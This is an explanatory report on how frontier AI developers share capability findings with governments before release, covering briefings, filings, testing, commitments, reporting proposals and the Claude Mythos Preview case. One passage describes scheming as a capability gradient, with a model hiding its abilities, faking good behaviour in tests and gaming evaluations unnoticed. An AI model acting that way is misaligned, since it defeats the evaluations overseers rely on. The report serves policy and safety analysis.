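# Government briefing before frontier model release: how developers share capability findings with national authorities

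## What a pre-release briefing is, and how it differs from testing, filing and approval

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models for only a small group of chosen partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the US government what the models could do before the launch, and that it was limiting the launch at the government's request.

In a pre-release briefing, an AI developer tells government officials what a model can do, what safeguards it has and how it will be released. Governments seek these briefings about frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Officials mostly want capability findings, which are evidence of what a model can do in areas such as cyber attack, biology, chemistry or autonomous action. A briefing differs from testing, in which officials examine the model themselves; from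 filing, in which the law requires the developer to submit documents; and from approval, in which the release must wait for a government decision. Press reports often confuse these processes, but officials who have only been briefed know much less about a model than officials who have tested it, and neither group can necessarily stop a release.

### Four forms of contact

The developer produces all the information in a briefing and chooses what to include. Officials can question the people in the room and ask for the data behind a chart, but they have no way to find what the company's staff overlooked or left out. The developer still makes the release decision. Briefings fit what the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, calls information sharing, an ongoing and usually two-way exchange that needs no particular event to trigger it and depends heavily on trust. Trust matters because,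 where no rule compels a company to mention a worrying result, the company has to believe that officials will keep the result confidential and react sensibly.

In pre-deployment testing, a government body runs its own tests on a model before the developer releases it. Officials no longer have to take the developer's word for whatever those tests cover. They still depend on the developer for access, including how long they have the model, whether its safeguards are on, and which version they get. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint can be more capable than the one officials tested.

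A required filing is a notice or document that a developer must by law give an authority. The developer writes it, as with a briefing, but the law sets its contents and deadline, so a company that omits required information breaks the law, not just a voluntary commitment. An authority that is entitled to receive a filing may not have the right to reject the model it describes.

Release approval is a government decision that a release depends on. Approval can be required by law, as with a licence, or it can exist only in practice, when a company could lawfully launch but will not do so against the government's wishes. Outsiders find approval in practice hard to recognise because, on paper, the company made the decision itself.

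| Form of contact | Who produces the information | Who can verify it | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release briefing | The developer | Officials, only by asking questions | The developer |
| Pre-deployment testing | The government body that runs the tests | The testers, within the access they have | The developer |
| Required filing | The developer, on terms that a law sets | The authority, as far as the law lets it demand evidence | The developer |
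| Release approval | The developer, sometimes with government test results | The authority that decides | The government |

One launch can involve several of these forms, and reporters can easily confuse them. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 described its partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios, in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), described around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, wrote of officials "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's wording could mean that it only gave the government a list, which would be a briefing, or that officials could remove names from the list, which would give them a power of approval over customers, whatever the law said.

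### Why governments want notice

Developers learn of a capability first because they train and test a model before releasing it. Axios reported that OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, so the company had known the main results for at least that long. The gap may be wider in other cases. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, in IBTimes UK, relayed an Axios report in which anonymous insiders described unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI as more powerful than the ones on sale. Outsiders cannot check how large the difference is.

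Governments care about the gap because defenders work more slowly than attackers. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in widely used software. A maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and send it out, and then every bank and water company that runs the software has to install it. An attacker with the same model needs only one flaw that someone has not yet patched. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up voluntary early access for the US government, names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with their defences. It also provides for a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches.

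The Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, that a review window lets agencies examine a model for offensive and defensive uses before the public has it, and may reveal ways to abuse it sooner. The argument is clearest in cyber security, where defenders can fix the vulnerabilities a model finds. There is no comparable fix when a model is found to help people make biological weapons, so early notice mostly gives time to strengthen the safeguards or reconsider the release.

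Giving notice also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. OpenAI objected to the limits on access at the GPT-5.6 launch, arguing that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. That objection applies more to delay than to briefing, because a developer can tell officials about a capability without postponing anything. How much delay to add depends on whether defenders need only a warning or also early access to the model.

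### Evaluations, system cards and safeguards

Most capability findings come from capability evaluations, in which an evaluator gives the model tasks that test a skill of concern, lets it work under set conditions, and scores what it produces. OpenAI ran such evaluations on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of its three new models, with the web browsers Chromium and Firefox as targets. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, its own risk rules.

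That conclusion holds for the conditions of the test. OpenAI warned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. An evaluation is therefore better evidence that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. An official who hears that a model "failed" a test has reason to ask how hard the testers tried.

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's evaluation results, its limits and the measures against misuse. Because anyone can read it, the developer may leave out details that would help an attacker. A confidential briefing can include those details.

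Safeguards are the training, filters and access limits that keep a model from using or giving away dangerous capabilities. OpenAI described several layers for GPT-5.6:

- The company trained the model to refuse prohibited requests.
- Automatic classifiers check the output as the model generates it, and in higher-risk cases they can pause it while a larger model reviews the conversation.
- A further review looks for patterns of misuse across an account.
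- Some users get more access than others.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated attacks against these defences, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts and contexts. The distinction between a model and its safeguards matters to officials because a model that looks harmless with its filters on can look dangerous without them, and a thief who copied the model would not have to run the company's filters.

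### The government bodies

The main US testing body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It has had agreements with developers for access to new models. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reports that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. That counterpart, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), also depends on developers' cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the two companies would not give UK AISI their new models to test.

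Executive Order 14409 brought the US National Security Agency (NSA) into the process. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The NSA director must consult the head of the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a cyber policy office, on that decision.

### From promises to required reports, and back

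The current American arrangements trace back to July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary promises that the Biden administration announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Among other things, the companies promised internal and external security testing before release and the sharing of information on AI risks with governments. The full text, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, is looser than the announcement suggests. Under the second commitment, companies would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments, through a forum or similar mechanism, on subjects including "dangerous or emergent capabilities". They would also engage with governments "as appropriate". The text sets no deadline before release for sharing information and names no office to receive it.

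In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, GovAI accordingly read the theme as more sharing between companies and more transparency towards the public. The commitment to public transparency was firmer. Under the sixth commitment, companies would publish a report for every significant new model in scope, including its safety evaluations and adversarial testing results, but they could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model released by then. The companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

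Three months later, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed by President Biden on 30 October, introduced a reporting duty. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples were helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with such capabilities met the definition even if it had safeguards against their use.

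Companies had to report on three things, and to go on reporting:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it;
- who owned and held a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST, the government's standards institute, issued guidance on red-teaming, the third item covered any red-teaming the company had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This wording left a gap, because a company that had not run a test had no result to report.

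As a stopgap, the order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do, but a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas it learns of a capability only by testing. The required filing could therefore reach officials well before any launch, but nothing in Section 4.2 allowed them to block or postpone a release.

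While that order was in force, the British and South Korean governments brought a wider group of companies together to sign a second set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 original signatories of May 2024 included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, with input from their home governments as appropriate, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. The companies themselves would judge whether a model had reached that point.

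Commitment VII comes closest to a promise of briefings. Companies would explain publicly how they were carrying out their commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would still share any details withheld for those reasons with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body those governments appoint. But this commitment is also qualified by the words "as appropriate", and it sets no deadline. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The British institute could receive their findings as another trusted actor, but the text does not specifically include it, as it does the home government. Commitment VIII adds that companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their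 models.

President Donald Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). His administration later explained in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The revocation ended the order's duty to report test results, but the Seoul promises did not depend on the order, and companies had also made them to the public and to other governments. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 returned to early notice through a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to the model itself. Its text states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It is also narrower than the 2023 order because its test for a covered model concerns only cyber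 capability. It therefore excludes a model with alarming results in biology but modest ones in hacking, which the Biden order's definition would have covered.

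## What a developer should tell the government, and at what point

The promises of 2023 and 2024 let companies decide what to tell a government and when. Two papers from 2024 offer more detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about what a report should contain and who should read it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) deals mainly with timing, and proposes that companies report the components of a dangerous capability before a model has the capability itself.

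### Sorting information by who needs it

Kolt and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, sort what a developer knows into three categories and use these to decide who should receive each kind of information.

| Category | What the developer reports | Examples from cyber security | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | How it trained the model, what it plans to train next, and what people use the model for | Known flaws in the software used for training; whether the company intends the model for offensive operations | Government only |
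| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities | Evidence that the model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards and internal reviews, including cases where these failed | How users reach the model, and how the company controls and audits access | Government, other developers, independent experts |

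The split is meant to protect trade secrets. A rival company can learn that a certain kind of model helps people write malware, and how another developer limited the damage, without learning how that developer trained the model. Rivals also have to contribute their own reports before they receive any. Independent experts are included because officials will not have a specialist for every risk. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A technique for training a model to behave as intended is both a safeguard and a commercial asset, and they do not settle who should see it.

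Capability findings belong under risks and harms, but officials need some of the other information to interpret them. Kolt and colleagues' list for biology includes the size and skill of the testing team, any extra tools or training the model had, and how much the model improved on methods that do not use AI. Without that comparison, a result can look far worse than it is, because a model that explains a laboratory procedure adds little danger if a textbook explains it equally well.

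Kolt and colleagues want the office that receives this information to be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial. They see no need for a single recipient. A cyber agency could take the cyber findings and a biosecurity agency the biological ones. They leave open whether a developer might report a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, which they concede may be harder to define.

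### Reporting the parts before the whole

Pistillo and Stix reviewed the laws, voluntary codes and company policies of 2024 and found that they were vague about what developers should share and unclear about when, and that disclosure generally came late. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish the system card, which included the risk scores, until August.

Pistillo and Stix propose that developers report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a dangerous capability requires. The idea comes from the event trees that nuclear engineers draw to trace how an accident could develop. They give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief has to be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which in turn takes good hand-eye coordination. Many harmless people have good coordination but far fewer can pick locks, so lock-picking is a stronger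 warning.

The paper arranges such skills in zones along a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The example it works through is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share:

- In the palest zones, the model can reason about itself and understands that others can affect it.
- Further along, it can reason about the oversight it is under and about pursuing its goals covertly.
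- Closer to the line, it can hide its abilities or fake good behaviour in tests, at first only under weak oversight and later under strong oversight.
- At the red end, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

Later skills depend on earlier ones. A model cannot see a need to undermine oversight unless it first understands that others can affect it.

Most company policies use levels instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, has three tiers for cyber attack. The lowest covers help that people could also get from public resources. The middle tier includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and the highest includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. These tiers rank results, whereas a zone map would list the skills that lead to them. Pistillo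 and Stix do not draw one for cyber attack, but it might run from reading unfamiliar code to finding a flaw, writing a working exploit for it, and chaining several exploits into an attack on a whole network. In OpenAI's browser tests, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the building blocks of an attack. Under the zone model, these would have been worth reporting as soon as the testers saw them.

In every zone, the developer discloses a skill when its own evaluation first detects it. As the skill gets closer to the red line, the receiving institute protects the report more tightly, perhaps first by marking the information as controlled and later by classifying it, and it may deal only with company staff who hold a security clearance. It also alerts its counterparts abroad if they can keep the information safe. The paper does not tie any zone to a government test, a delay or a limit on release, so an official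 would know how close the danger is and how carefully to store the report, but would still have to work out what to do.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a hypothetical government-led effort to build very powerful AI, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that a project must report and those that trigger a pause. A similar buffer for private companies would make early reporting easier, because a developer could raise a concern without stopping its own work.

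The zone model also has a weakness, because a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it, whereas engineers design a reactor for a given power level. This limits the comparison Pistillo and Stix make with laser makers and nuclear plant operators, who already declare how powerful their equipment is before anyone uses it. A model might also reach a dangerous result by a route nobody mapped, in which case the expected warning signs would never appear.

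### Choosing the moment

A developer could first brief officials when signs of a capability appear during training, when training ends, when the model is nearly final, or a few days before launch.

The earliest notice, which Pistillo and Stix favour, gives the developer the most time to strengthen its safeguards while the model is still changing, and gives agencies the most time to find the right experts. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on each checkpoint, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling danger. The chance of at least one false alarm per checkpoint is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer reports only when the same test signals danger on two checkpoints in a row, that chance falls to about 5%. However, repeating a test reduces only random errors, and a badly designed test will still give the same wrong result on both checkpoints.

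By the end of training, the developer can run its full set of tests on a more stable model. The developer may not have finished the safeguards, so officials see what the model can do without them, which can overstate the danger of the product customers will get. The tests can also understate what the model can do, so OpenAI's governance framework treats a one-time test as a lower bound.

A briefing at the end of training can give officials months before launch or only weeks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, though OpenAI's own testing may have started earlier. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April.

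Under the US framework, the government asks for access when a model is nearly final. Findings from this stage best match the coming release, and officials can examine the model and its safeguards together. But by then the company has usually planned its launch, and a serious problem may take longer to fix than the time left. Late changes can also make the results out of date. For example, if the developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many harmless requests, earlier tests of that filter no longer describe the product.

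A developer that briefs the government in the last few days before release can describe the release almost exactly, and agencies can still warn the operators of important systems. But officials have no time for long tests, and software makers have no time to write patches. Only a delay would give them more time, so briefing officials this late may well lead them to make the most disruptive request.

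These trade-offs favour several briefings over one. A developer could send a short notice after the first confirmed sign of a concerning capability, an update whenever the results change materially, and a full account once the model is nearly final. This largely removes the need to choose between a fixed date and a capability threshold, a choice Kolt and colleagues left open. Reaching the threshold would prompt the first contact, and the fixed date would ensure a full briefing even if tests had found nothing alarming.

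### A worked example

The briefing below is invented, including the company, the model and every number. It reports a new cyber capability five weeks before a planned launch.

| Item | Invented briefing |
|---|---|
| Finding | Starting from one employee's account on a simulated company network, the model took over the central server without human help in 9 of 50 runs. In 4 of those 9 it used a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access program that real hospitals and water companies run. |
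| Test conditions | The network had 20 machines with ordinary security settings and nobody watching for intruders. The model could run commands and had eight hours per run. We used a checkpoint from two weeks ago, and training continues. |
| Uncertainty | The success rate was 18%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 31%. The interval reflects chance only. Better tools could raise the rate, and active defenders could lower it. |
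| Safeguards | Off in these runs. In 50 further runs with safeguards on, the model refused or our filters stopped it every time. In those runs we asked for the attack openly. |
| Previous model | 0 of 50 runs under the same conditions, with safeguards off. |
| Not tested | Networks with active defenders, because our test network cannot yet simulate them; industrial control systems, because we have none; attempts to trick the model past its safeguards, which start next week. |
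| Release plan | A limited preview in five weeks for 30 organisations that defend networks. Public release four weeks later, if a patch for the remote-access program is out. |
| Requested action | Within five working days, name an official who can help us reach the program's maker. Within three weeks, test this checkpoint with safeguards off and tell us whether you get similar results. |

The number of runs matters because the model fails most of the time. If its true success rate is 18%, a developer that stops after five runs has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that the model cannot do the task. The comparison with the previous model matters even more. That model had no successes in 50 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. This is below the new model's range of 10% to 31%, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

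Delaney and colleagues set standards for reports to regulators that also suit a briefing like this. They want developers to state uncertainty openly, explain why any evidence is missing and present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. In this case, an official could argue that the unguarded network makes the model look too dangerous, or that the eight-hour limit makes it look too weak. Delaney and colleagues also ask for a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring rules and the software around the model, so that others can repeat the test.

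Suppose the same company had instead sent this message, also invented: "Internal tests show improved cyber capabilities. Our safeguards performed strongly, and we have seen no successful attack on a defended network. We plan a phased release and will keep you informed."

Every sentence in the note is true, but "improved" could mean a rise from 40% to 45% as easily as one from zero to 18%. The company saw no successful attack on a defended network because it never tried one. The safeguards "performed strongly" against people who asked openly for an attack, which a determined attacker would not do. Worst of all, the note omits the flaw in the remote-access program and makes no request, so an official could reasonably file it and take no further action. Nobody would then contact the program's maker, and hospitals would get no patch before the preview.

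The flaw itself could go through coordinated disclosure, the established practice in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends similar arrangements for flaws in AI systems, with standard report forms, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and centres that pass reports to whoever has subscribed to a topic. A government agency could subscribe to everything with a cyber security impact. This process suits a jailbreak, which the developer can fix and which may also work on other companies' models. A dangerous capability is less suited to it, because defenders may want to buy the model for the same skill, and a patch that removed the skill would spoil the product.

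*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, where parties could share their work, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities can be sensitive. A technical annex that lets officials repeat a test may also show a thief how to get the most out of a stolen model, so it needs tighter protection than the summary.

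### What developers promise in their own rules

Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for what the company will do when a model becomes dangerous. Some frameworks include a promise to inform governments, but the triggers differ and are rarely precise.

Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" to mark when a model could cause severe harm. If the company judges that a model at one of these levels creates an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public, it "aim[s] to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This information may include evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk. The paper gave the provision a score of 50% because words such as "may" and "aim to" leave it vague. The word "unmitigated" also means that the provision does not apply if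 the company decides its safeguards deal with the risk, although officials might want to check that judgement.

In October 2024 Anthropic made a firmer promise. According to Pistillo and Stix, its policy committed the company to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second AI Safety Level (ASL-2). They could not tell from the text when it would do so. Anthropic has since rebuilt the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original tied capability levels to required protections and promised a pause if the company could not provide them in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

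That version includes a plan to inform officials about AI systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. For such systems, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying threats, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share this material "with policymakers". That would help a health agency prepare, and it may need such advice more than it needs a test score. The plan does not specify how long before a release Anthropic should share the material, and it would not cover the cyber capability in the invented briefing.

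OpenAI's published thresholds mainly govern safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In the 2023 version, Pistillo and Stix found no mechanism for notifying governments. OpenAI's newer governance framework commits the company to report safety incidents to the appropriate authorities when the law requires it. But a capability found in a routine test may not count as an incident, because an incident is something that has already gone wrong.

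Under one of its internal rules, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. The same rule would make a good trigger for briefings. Officials would hear about doubtful cases while the answer was still open, but they would also hear about more models that turned out to be harmless.

### Models that only the company uses

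A briefing timed to a release misses any model the company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that many rules apply only when a company deploys a system or puts it on the market. Outsiders also have less information about internal use, because it doesn't produce the public signals that a launch does. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know about progress in automating AI research in particular, before anyone builds systems that can do it. Companies may have more reason to keep those systems internal than any others.

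Delaney and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding when to report. It covers any model that poses more risk than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes its aims harder to check. If new evidence undermines the developer's safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, the developer updates the regulator within 14 days. Otherwise a quarterly report is enough. In the invented example, a safety case that rested on the model's inability to attack a network would have failed once the model succeeded in 9 of 50 runs. The update would be due within 14 days, whether or not the company planned a launch.

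Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a similar rhythm: a report after any significant change, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also have companies report a new sensitive use, such as a model generating training data for its successor, even when the safety case still holds. If a company could report on only a few matters, they would start with these:

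- the worrying behaviours it watches for, and how it would respond to them
- how the internal model's capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards in place
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how

Charnock and colleagues note that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but officials can learn more from reports triggered by change, though these depend on the company noticing the change. A schedule alone is not enough, because Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use before its announcement would fit between two quarterly reports.

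Two earlier proposals would involve outsiders sooner. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies give selected outsiders evaluation results and a system card before internal use begins, and suggests that they draw up disaster plans with governments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests continuous evaluation of internal models, and interviews or surveys of technical staff. Interviews could reveal concerns that no benchmark measures, though staff might speak less freely if their employer could trace comments back to them.

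### Noise, trade secrets and liability

Critics of early reporting have good evidence that the reports will be noisy. *The Closing Window*, which supports more transparency, concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. *The Singapore Consensus* says the science of evaluating frontier models is at an early stage and notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after release. An official who receives many uncertain warnings may start to ignore them, or may demand restrictions on a harmless model.

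Pistillo and Stix reply in effect that waiting is worse, because officials who hear only when a model reaches the red line have little time to respond. Their zones also help officials rank warnings, since a skill far from the line is less worrying than one close to it. These arguments strongly support sending early notices, but they do little to justify acting on them without further checks. The same logic applies to the buffer between reporting and pausing.

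Companies also worry about their secrets. News of an unreleased model's abilities could help competitors, and Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that it could encourage them to cut corners on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers wait until deployment to share detailed results. Pistillo and Stix answer that sharing with a neutral government institute removes much of that danger, because the institute does not compete with the companies and keeps the information confidential. Kolt and colleagues would limit the exposure further by letting a developer choose which agencies see the most sensitive findings. They also suggest removing company names from reports that go to rivals and experts, but admit that readers may guess the source from the tests. Readers would often be able to do so because there are so few companies at the frontier.

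Liability is harder to deal with, because a company that reports a danger creates a record that someone may later use against it in court. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing. They propose safe harbours, which protect companies from liability arising from their reports, and penalties for false or careless reporting. Pistillo and Stix cite European cartel law, under which the first company to come forward with sufficient evidence pays no fine.

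The two papers differ on how much power the recipient should have. Pistillo and Stix prefer institutes that are not regulators, because companies will speak more freely to an office that cannot punish them. Kolt and colleagues want recipients with the legal authority to respond. An institute without powers may hear about a danger first but only be able to ask the company to wait, while companies may tell an agency with powers only what the law requires. For bodies such as the EU's AI Office, which both studies models and enforces the law, Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall. Staff who receive early findings would not share them with enforcement staff. This would also keep serious warnings from the people with the power to act on them, so the firewall would need an exception for emergencies, and companies would want to know in advance what counts as one.

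## Direct briefings of officials: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. When Anthropic began using it internally in February 2026, no federal order required the company to tell the government what the model could do. Anthropic briefed officials voluntarily and chose which ones to brief. The company was fighting the Defense Department in court that spring, which made it harder for agencies to act on the briefings.

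### Whom Anthropic briefed, and when

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's main public statement, announced the model on 7 April and a programme that let selected organisations use it to repair important software. Anthropic wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". It also offered to help federal, state and local representatives assess the risks. The announcement doesn't name any official or agency, or give a date for the discussions.

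An unnamed Anthropic official told Nextgov that the company had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities before any external release (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). The talks included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect services such as power and banking from cyber attack. Anthropic named the same two agencies to Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). In mid-April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed on the record that the company had briefed the Trump administration (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026). Clark said that the government needs to know about such systems and that Anthropic would keep it informed about future ones (Exame, *Mythos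 Preview foi apresentado ao governo dos EUA, diz confundador da Anthropic*, 2026).

None of these accounts gives a date for the first briefing. Axios reported on 29 March, in *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026), that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyber attacks much more likely that year. Axios did not name its sources. A draft Anthropic blog post about the model had already leaked by then, so some officials may have learned about the model from the news.

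It is also unclear whether Anthropic briefed officials before it gave private companies the model. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed officials before launching Project Glasswing, which could mean early April. Nextgov heard that the briefing came "before any external release", which would put it in March at the latest, because Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If officials were briefed only shortly before the launch, some companies may have had the model before the government knew what it could do.

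Anthropic has not published what it showed officials, but its announcement gives some idea. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

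Software makers had repaired these examples, but Cyber Daily reported that 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash for many of them, which can later prove what the company found without revealing it now. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have said whether officials received details of unpatched flaws or only a description of the model's skill. CISA could have started warning the operators of affected systems if it had the details, but it would have learned little more from a general description than to expect more attacks.

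### Classified briefings for Congress

On Thursday 23 April, just over two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. A committee aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*) that the sessions covered recent frontier models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. The new models included Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI was releasing in tiers. OpenAI said it had also briefed the White House and several House and Senate committees that week. Anthropic described its session as part of its regular contact with congressional staff.

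Members of the committee also attended a separate briefing that week on jailbroken models, which are models whose safeguards someone has bypassed. They saw how these models could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing, and several came out alarmed. One of them, Representative Andy Ogles, said that most of what he had seen was easy to obtain. His alarm is therefore weak evidence of how Congress viewed Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

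Committee staff can do little about a particular model, because they advise members who write laws, question officials and set budgets, and most of that takes months. An agency can act within days. The NSA can test a model, CISA can warn a water company, the Treasury can call banks to a meeting and the Commerce Department can restrict exports.

Congress can change things that agencies cannot, such as their budgets. In April, CISA's acting director told lawmakers that he had fewer resources than he would like, while President Trump was proposing to cut up to $707 million from the agency's budget, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A committee that has heard what Mythos Preview can do can better judge that cut. But the briefing came too late to influence the first release, since Anthropic's partners already had the model.

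### What followed

Much of the government's reaction could have come from the leak or the public announcement as easily as from the briefings. The restricted release was Anthropic's own decision. The company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it first needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, and did not mention any request from officials.

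The best evidence that a briefing itself had an effect concerns Vice President JD Vance. Citing several media reports, TheWrap wrote in *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* that Vance became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, and that he urged the heads of AI companies to work together on a call in April. Reuters, in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), relayed a CNBC report that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, on a call a week before the release. The lists of participants differ, so these may be two separate calls. Because the call Reuters described took place before the announcement, the announcement could not have prompted it, though the leak might have.

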